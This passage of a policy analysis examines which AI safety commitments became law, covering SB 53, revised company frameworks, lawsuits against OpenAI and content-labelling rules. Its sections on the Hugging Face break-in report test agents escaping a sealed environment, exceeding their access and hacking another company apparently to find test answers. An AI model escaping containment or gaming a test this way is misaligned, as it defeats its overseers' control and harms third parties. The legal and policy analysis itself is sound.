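The February 2026 change is harder to defend this way. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts some of the most demanding measures in the second group. For example, Singhal notes that the policy recommends, as an industry standard, that developers of systems with a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" have a strong argument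 that those systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage.

Anthropic justified weakening its promise by citing competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the careless ones take the lead and nobody is safer. This is a serious argument, and close to the one Anthropic made for SB 53 in 2025. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic weakened its promise, but the law did not prevent the change.

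OpenAI had dealt with the same pressure earlier. Its clause about rivals requires it, among other conditions, to first confirm that the risks have really changed and to say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements. But the clause ties OpenAI's safeguards to the conduct of its least careful competitor, which is roughly what a common legal minimum should prevent.

### Enforcing a company's own words

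SB 53 gives these documents legal force but lets developers rewrite them. A company can therefore violate the act by quietly ignoring its own framework, but not by openly relaxing it.

Companies also have some choice over which document the state can enforce. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, even though that policy was the earliest well-known example of the kind of framework SB 53 makes compulsory. Anthropic loosened the voluntary policy in February.

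The first alleged breach came within six weeks of the act taking effect and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without them.

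OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and pointed to the report it published with the model, which explained the intended meaning. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the same documents unambiguous.

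No court has ruled on this, and the law is unclear. Courts usually read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would help the Midas Project's case, but they tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, which would help OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the explanation in the model's report amounted to a change in the framework. If it did, OpenAI should have published a revised version with its reasons.

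The dispute also gives every developer a reason to make less specific commitments. OpenAI faced the allegation only because its framework set out a fairly specific safeguard for a particular level of risk. A company that had promised "appropriate" measures would have been much harder to accuse. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the duty is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and then be honest about it.

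The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 it had announced no penalty under SB 53, but it has plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

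### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the act's reporting rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they inferred that it might store the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

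KQED concluded that California's law didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody was hurt, and the law's clause on models that deceive their developers exempts safety tests.

That exception may not apply here, because it covers only deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking. A prosecutor could argue that the agents really deceived OpenAI when they escaped a sealed environment without alerting anyone. But the prosecutor would also have to show that the episode materially raised the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five private datasets, which is far from enough to show that.

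Even a reportable incident would not have become public, because developers report to the state, whose emergency services office does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many reports developers filed in the act's first year, or whether they filed all they should have.

Officials learned much more after the state started a formal investigation. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, they allege that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed 27 of them. If those figures are right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of the incidents, and SB 53's reporting rules may not have required it to report any of the rest.

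### Lawsuits under older laws

Two lawsuits over the break-in show which laws people use when an AI company causes harm. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed the first on 29 September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST's suit relies on the same computer fraud statute as the class action against OpenAI, and brings the claim through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over a business's unlawful practices.

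Because that statute covers only knowing access, LASST has to connect OpenAI's staff to the agents' actions. It tries to do so with a timeline, described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and on 26 June took control of the internal tool they had escaped through. OpenAI allegedly took that copy of the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July.

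LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". That probably isn't enough to prove that a company knew what its agents were doing, since the company can accept responsibility for them and still deny that anyone there knew.

LASST's second problem is that the victim, Hugging Face, hasn't sued. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must show its own injury. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, so the claim has some chance. LASST is seeking court orders against further break-ins but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

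The state's own suit followed on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, when it knew that its safeguards were inadequate and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

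California could have accused OpenAI of breaking its SB 53 framework, but it sued under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community. Both are far older and broader than SB 53. Neither requires a risk of mass death, and a court can use them to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

The penalties may also be larger, though they look smaller. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. One violation for each of 80 incidents would total only $400,000. But courts have some freedom in counting violations, and in cases about misleading statements they can count every communication that misled someone. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated at $1,250 per violation.

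SB 53 is still useful because it requires large developers to disclose more about their safety practices. The state's argument depends on comparing what OpenAI said about those practices with what it did. Officials can check each framework and transparency report in the same way, and punish companies under the general law against deception. The Federal Trade Commission used the same method against Everalbum.

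| Matter | Who alleges it | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards | The Midas Project | SB 53 | OpenAI disputes it; no public action by the state |
| Unauthorised access to Hugging Face | LASST | Computer fraud statute, through the Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI disputes it; undecided |
| Unsafe testing and misleading statements about safety | California's attorney general | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | OpenAI disputes it; undecided |

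Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman in June, asked a court in September for a temporary order to block the development of models without independent oversight. Such an order would be stricter than anything in the frontier AI laws that states have passed.

OpenAI changed some of its practices before anyone sued it over Hugging Face. In a report on 26 August it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 didn't require those steps, and the state hadn't yet announced its investigation. The embarrassment of the incident, and perhaps the expectation of lawsuits, seems to have influenced the company more than the act did.

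OpenAI also changed its position on SB 53. It lobbied against the act in 2025, but in August 2026 its global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that the act should go further. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) said stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI could plausibly want both stronger safeguards and that advantage, since a company that has just had to tighten its own testing would naturally prefer its rivals to have to take the same precautions.

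## Why do some commitments survive lawmaking and others fall?

California, New York and Illinois all made safety frameworks compulsory but left out the duty to be able to shut a model down. Lawmakers may keep a provision because companies already do what it requires, because it costs little to follow, because a regulator can check it, or because a visible harm has made the public demand it. The first three explanations all fit the requirement to publish a framework, so the most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes.

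### What each explanation predicts

If existing practice determines which commitments survive, we would expect a new law to require roughly what the leading companies were doing the year before, and to omit any duty that none of them performs. Companies have a motive to bring this about. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, that large companies may want to write their current practices into law because this spares them new spending and forces competitors to match them. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that the act would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

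If cost determines which commitments become law, a cheap duty should pass even if no company performs it yet, and an expensive one should fail even if a few careful companies already do.

If commitments survive because compliance is easy to check, we would expect lawmakers to keep duties with a yes-or-no answer, such as publishing a document by a certain date, and drop those that rest on a judgement. Governor Hochul's objection to New York's ban on "unreasonable risk" fits this explanation.

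If visible harm determines which commitments survive lawmaking, laws should address the harms that make the news. Only this explanation predicts that lawmakers will sometimes impose expensive duties that no company had accepted.

### Six duties compared

| Duty | Already practice? | Cheap? | Checkable? | Visible harm by 2025? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, at most leading developers | Yes | Yes | No | Kept in three states |
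| Report incidents | Partly | Yes | Poorly, since an unreported incident stays hidden | Little | Narrowed |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Modest fee, but an outsider judges the company | Yes | No | Dropped in California and New York, enacted in Illinois |
| Shutdown capability | Probably, for models a company runs itself | Yes for those models, impossible for downloaded copies | Yes | No | Dropped |
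| Liability for harm | No | No, the cost has no ceiling | Needs no regulator, since victims can sue | Some | Mostly dropped |
| Limits on energy use | No | No | Yes, with a meter | Spread thinly over everyone | Dropped, apart from documentation |

Existing practice correctly predicts whether framework requirements survive lawmaking, and whether audit requirements do in two out of three states. It is a worse predictor for shutdown requirements. A company that runs a model on its own servers can presumably switch it off, yet California's legislators dropped even the requirement that companies say they can.

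How easily a commitment can be checked is the weakest explanation for whether it survives. A regulator can easily find out whether an audit took place or how much electricity a data centre used, yet lawmakers mostly declined to require audits or energy limits. The explanation clearly fits one case in the EU. The European Commission proposed to stop requiring companies to register systems that the companies themselves had judged not to be high-risk. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the proposal failed, and companies must still register, with simpler paperwork.

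Cost and lost discretion together explain a commitment's survival better than cost alone. An auditor's fee is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but the auditor may contradict the company. CSIS similarly thinks the light wording of the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposed framework reflects a wish to keep decisions inside the company, which need not mean a wish to do less about safety.

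Liability leaves companies even less discretion, because a court decides afterwards whether they accepted too much risk. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, while SB 53 allows only civil penalties for breaking its own rules. In Europe, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove their case. California did adopt a liability rule that stops defendants from blaming their AI's autonomy, but it costs a company nothing until someone sues.

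Whistleblower protection is the main problem for the cost explanation. CSIS describes it as highly effective and cheap, and most of the texts CSIS compared include it. New York dropped it anyway, and California removed it for contractors.

Visible harm explains little about which frontier duties survive, because most of them concern disasters that have not happened. The cases suggest that a duty not prompted by visible harm survives mainly when companies already accept it and keep control of the decisions. But six overlapping cases can't settle the question, and some of the ratings are debatable.

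### Labelling, a duty that hardened almost everywhere

Labels on AI-generated content are different because lawmakers could point to victims. In 2023 the companies promised the White House they would develop watermarks or similar marks for audio, images and video made by their publicly available systems. The marks would identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user. The companies also promised tools that would show whether their own systems had made a given item. They gave no date for the marks or the tools.

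The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) contains nearly the same elements. Providers must embed a hidden mark with their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool, which must not reveal personal data. The EU and China also require labels, but their rules apply to different people.

| | 2023 pledge | California | EU, Article 50 | China, 2025 measures |
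|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Signatories | AI providers with over a million monthly users; later also large platforms, model-hosting sites and device makers | Providers of any size; deployers that publish deepfakes or certain texts | AI services, content platforms, app stores and users who post |
| Content | Sound, images, video | Sound, images, video | The same, plus text | The same, plus text and virtual scenes |
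| How | Watermark or origin data; detection tool | Hidden mark; visible label if the user wants one; detection tool | Machine-readable mark from the provider; visible notice from the deployer | Visible label and hidden data in the file |
| From when | No date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Delay | None to delay | Seven months | Four months for systems already on the market | None |
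| Penalty | None | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Under other laws |

China's rules cover the most people. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling material, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025). California instead lets users decide whether to add a visible label, and they may not want to.

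The delays were short. California moved its start from January to August 2026 to match the EU's date, according to the National Law Review. The EU then gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, rather than February 2027, as the Commission had proposed. By comparison, the EU postponed its rules on hiring and credit-scoring systems by 16 months.

The 2023 pledge can't be the source of all these laws. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes the Chinese measures as carrying out earlier regulations, one of which had required marks on synthetic content since January 2023, six months before the pledge. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would already have required people to disclose deepfakes. Of the three, only California's act looks much like the pledge.

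Statutes can also influence voluntary codes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code less than eight weeks before the EU's duty began. The chairs of the group that wrote the code's marking rules said California's act had played "an instrumental role" in their work. They were probably being generous, since the quote comes from a press release by the Office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the act.

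These governments faced the same kind of harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the act, describes fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade pupils at a California school, a company that lost $25.6 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues, and a fake recording that spread days before Slovakia's 2023 election. In China, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. China's regulator published its draft shortly before those videos spread, so they may have strengthened support for the rule but did not prompt it.

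Labels do little about the worst of these harms. A fake nude image humiliates a pupil even if everyone knows it is fake, and a fraudster can use a tool that adds no mark. Becker himself acknowledges that some marks don't survive file compression or deliberate attacks. So legislatures probably acted because the harm was visible and chose labels because they cost little.

Audits lacked both advantages that image marking had. Software can mark millions of images at little cost, while an audit needs skilled outsiders with access to the company's secrets. The disasters that audits are supposed to prevent also have no victims yet to testify at a hearing.

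The difference appears in industry's positions too. TechNet, a technology association, opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, but offered to support SB 1000 with amendments. The committee recorded no opposition to SB 1000. That bill would extend the labelling act to providers of any size. It would also delete the duty to offer a visible label, because such labels can make people assume that anything unlabelled is real. That duty still applied when the act took effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

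### What the evidence on lobbying can show

Lobbying could produce much the same pattern, since companies fight hardest against the duties that would cost them most. Lobbying is hard to measure because most of it happens in private.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States, and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts in 15 interviews said agenda-setting, or affecting which problems and solutions policymakers consider, was an important way for companies to influence policy. Experts in 13 mentioned direct advocacy. One expert worried that voluntary commitments, including the White House pledges, in effect set the agenda for regulation. If so, existing practice survives partly because legislators start from a list that companies wrote.

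Most of the experts feared industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. Most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, meaning bent it to private interests at the public's expense. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they call AI companies' influence a growing threat to the rule of law.

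The interview counts measure how many experts raised a channel, not how well it works. The interviewers showed the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before any state had passed a frontier safety law, so they can't explain why a particular clause fell.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, and its German counterpart LobbyControl, looks at one text, the EU's code for general-purpose models. It quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, the two groups claim that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting, while more than 1,000 participants gave feedback. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered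 down AI Code of Practice* that the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. In June 2025 the groups complained about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions.

This is good evidence that companies had access and used it. It is weaker evidence of what that access achieved, because the report came out in April 2025, before the code was final. The final code kept outside evaluation, which industry had wanted to make optional, and Meta refused to sign it. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group critical of corporate power, puts EU lobbying spending by five large technology companies at more than €35 million in 2025, but that total covers lobbying on all technology rules.

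The best evidence that opposition affects which provisions survive comes from California's own records. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53, including by removing the audits, "to address opposition concerns". The committee listed nine organisations that opposed the bill outright or unless amended, and more than 50 supporters, including Anthropic, labour unions and the University of California. The number of organisations on each side is therefore a poor guide to their influence.

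The business groups also objected to the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and to special whistleblower rules for one industry, but the act kept both. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. But the governor had vetoed the previous bill, so legislators had reason to cut this one even without lobbying. The public record doesn't show how much each pressure contributed.

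Disclosed positions also miss some opposition, because a company can stay neutral and let its trade association oppose a bill. Meta did not campaign against the final text, according to CPO Magazine's *California’s Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, still opposed it.

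### When a cut is good lawmaking

Some provisions deserve to fall, such as a shutdown duty that covers downloaded copies. A company can't reasonably be expected to meet a standard that nobody has written. A law that gets the technology wrong can also do damage. In 2026, before his own labelling act had taken effect, Becker wrote that it did not accurately describe the leading marking technologies.

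Timing helps distinguish these cuts from concessions. If the difficulty is temporary, lawmakers can postpone the duty instead of deleting it, as the EU did when its technical standards were late. A shortage of auditors in 2025 was a weak reason to delete California's audit duty, which would not have started until 2030. A better argument is that nobody knew in 2025 what an auditor of frontier models should look for, and that the legislature could add the duty later.

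Other cuts are harder to defend as technical corrections. The dropped ban on retaliating against contractors, for example, needed no auditors or standards. Industry argued that California's general whistleblower law was enough, but Governor Newsom's expert group had pointed out that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may break no law, so ordinary protections might not cover someone who reports it. The lower penalty is also hard to defend this way. The act ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so even a $10 million ceiling would not have required a heavy fine for the paperwork errors that worried business groups.

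### Laws that went further, and duties that came back

Several laws went beyond any code. The EU's ban on "nudification" systems had no precedent in its ethics guidelines. The 2023 pledge covered only the output of the signatories' own AI systems, but California amended its labelling act in 2025 to cover companies that publish or record content as well as those that generate it. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must show people the origin data attached to content and may not knowingly remove it. Sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that omits the required marks. From 2028, new cameras and phones must mark genuine recordings by default, as far as technically feasible.

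These additions fit the visible-harm explanation, since they concern deepfakes with identifiable victims. Alarm about frontier models has produced fewer binding rules. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said the White House was studying an order under which such models would be "proven safe" before release. According to CSIS, the order issued in June was voluntary. The White House accord that followed the summer's break-ins was also voluntary.

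California may be an exception. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September Newsom had signed bills on chatbots and independent audits, a year after legislators removed audits from SB 53. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, but the timing doesn't prove a connection, because Californian legislators usually introduce bills in the winter. A law on audits also may not restore the duty removed from SB 53.

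Illinois fits the pattern worst. Its governor signed a compulsory audit requirement four days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when neither existing practice nor a disaster had created demand for one. The requirement may have passed because legislators used a clause that New York had already drafted, attached it to an act that companies had largely accepted in California, and gave developers until 2028 to prepare.
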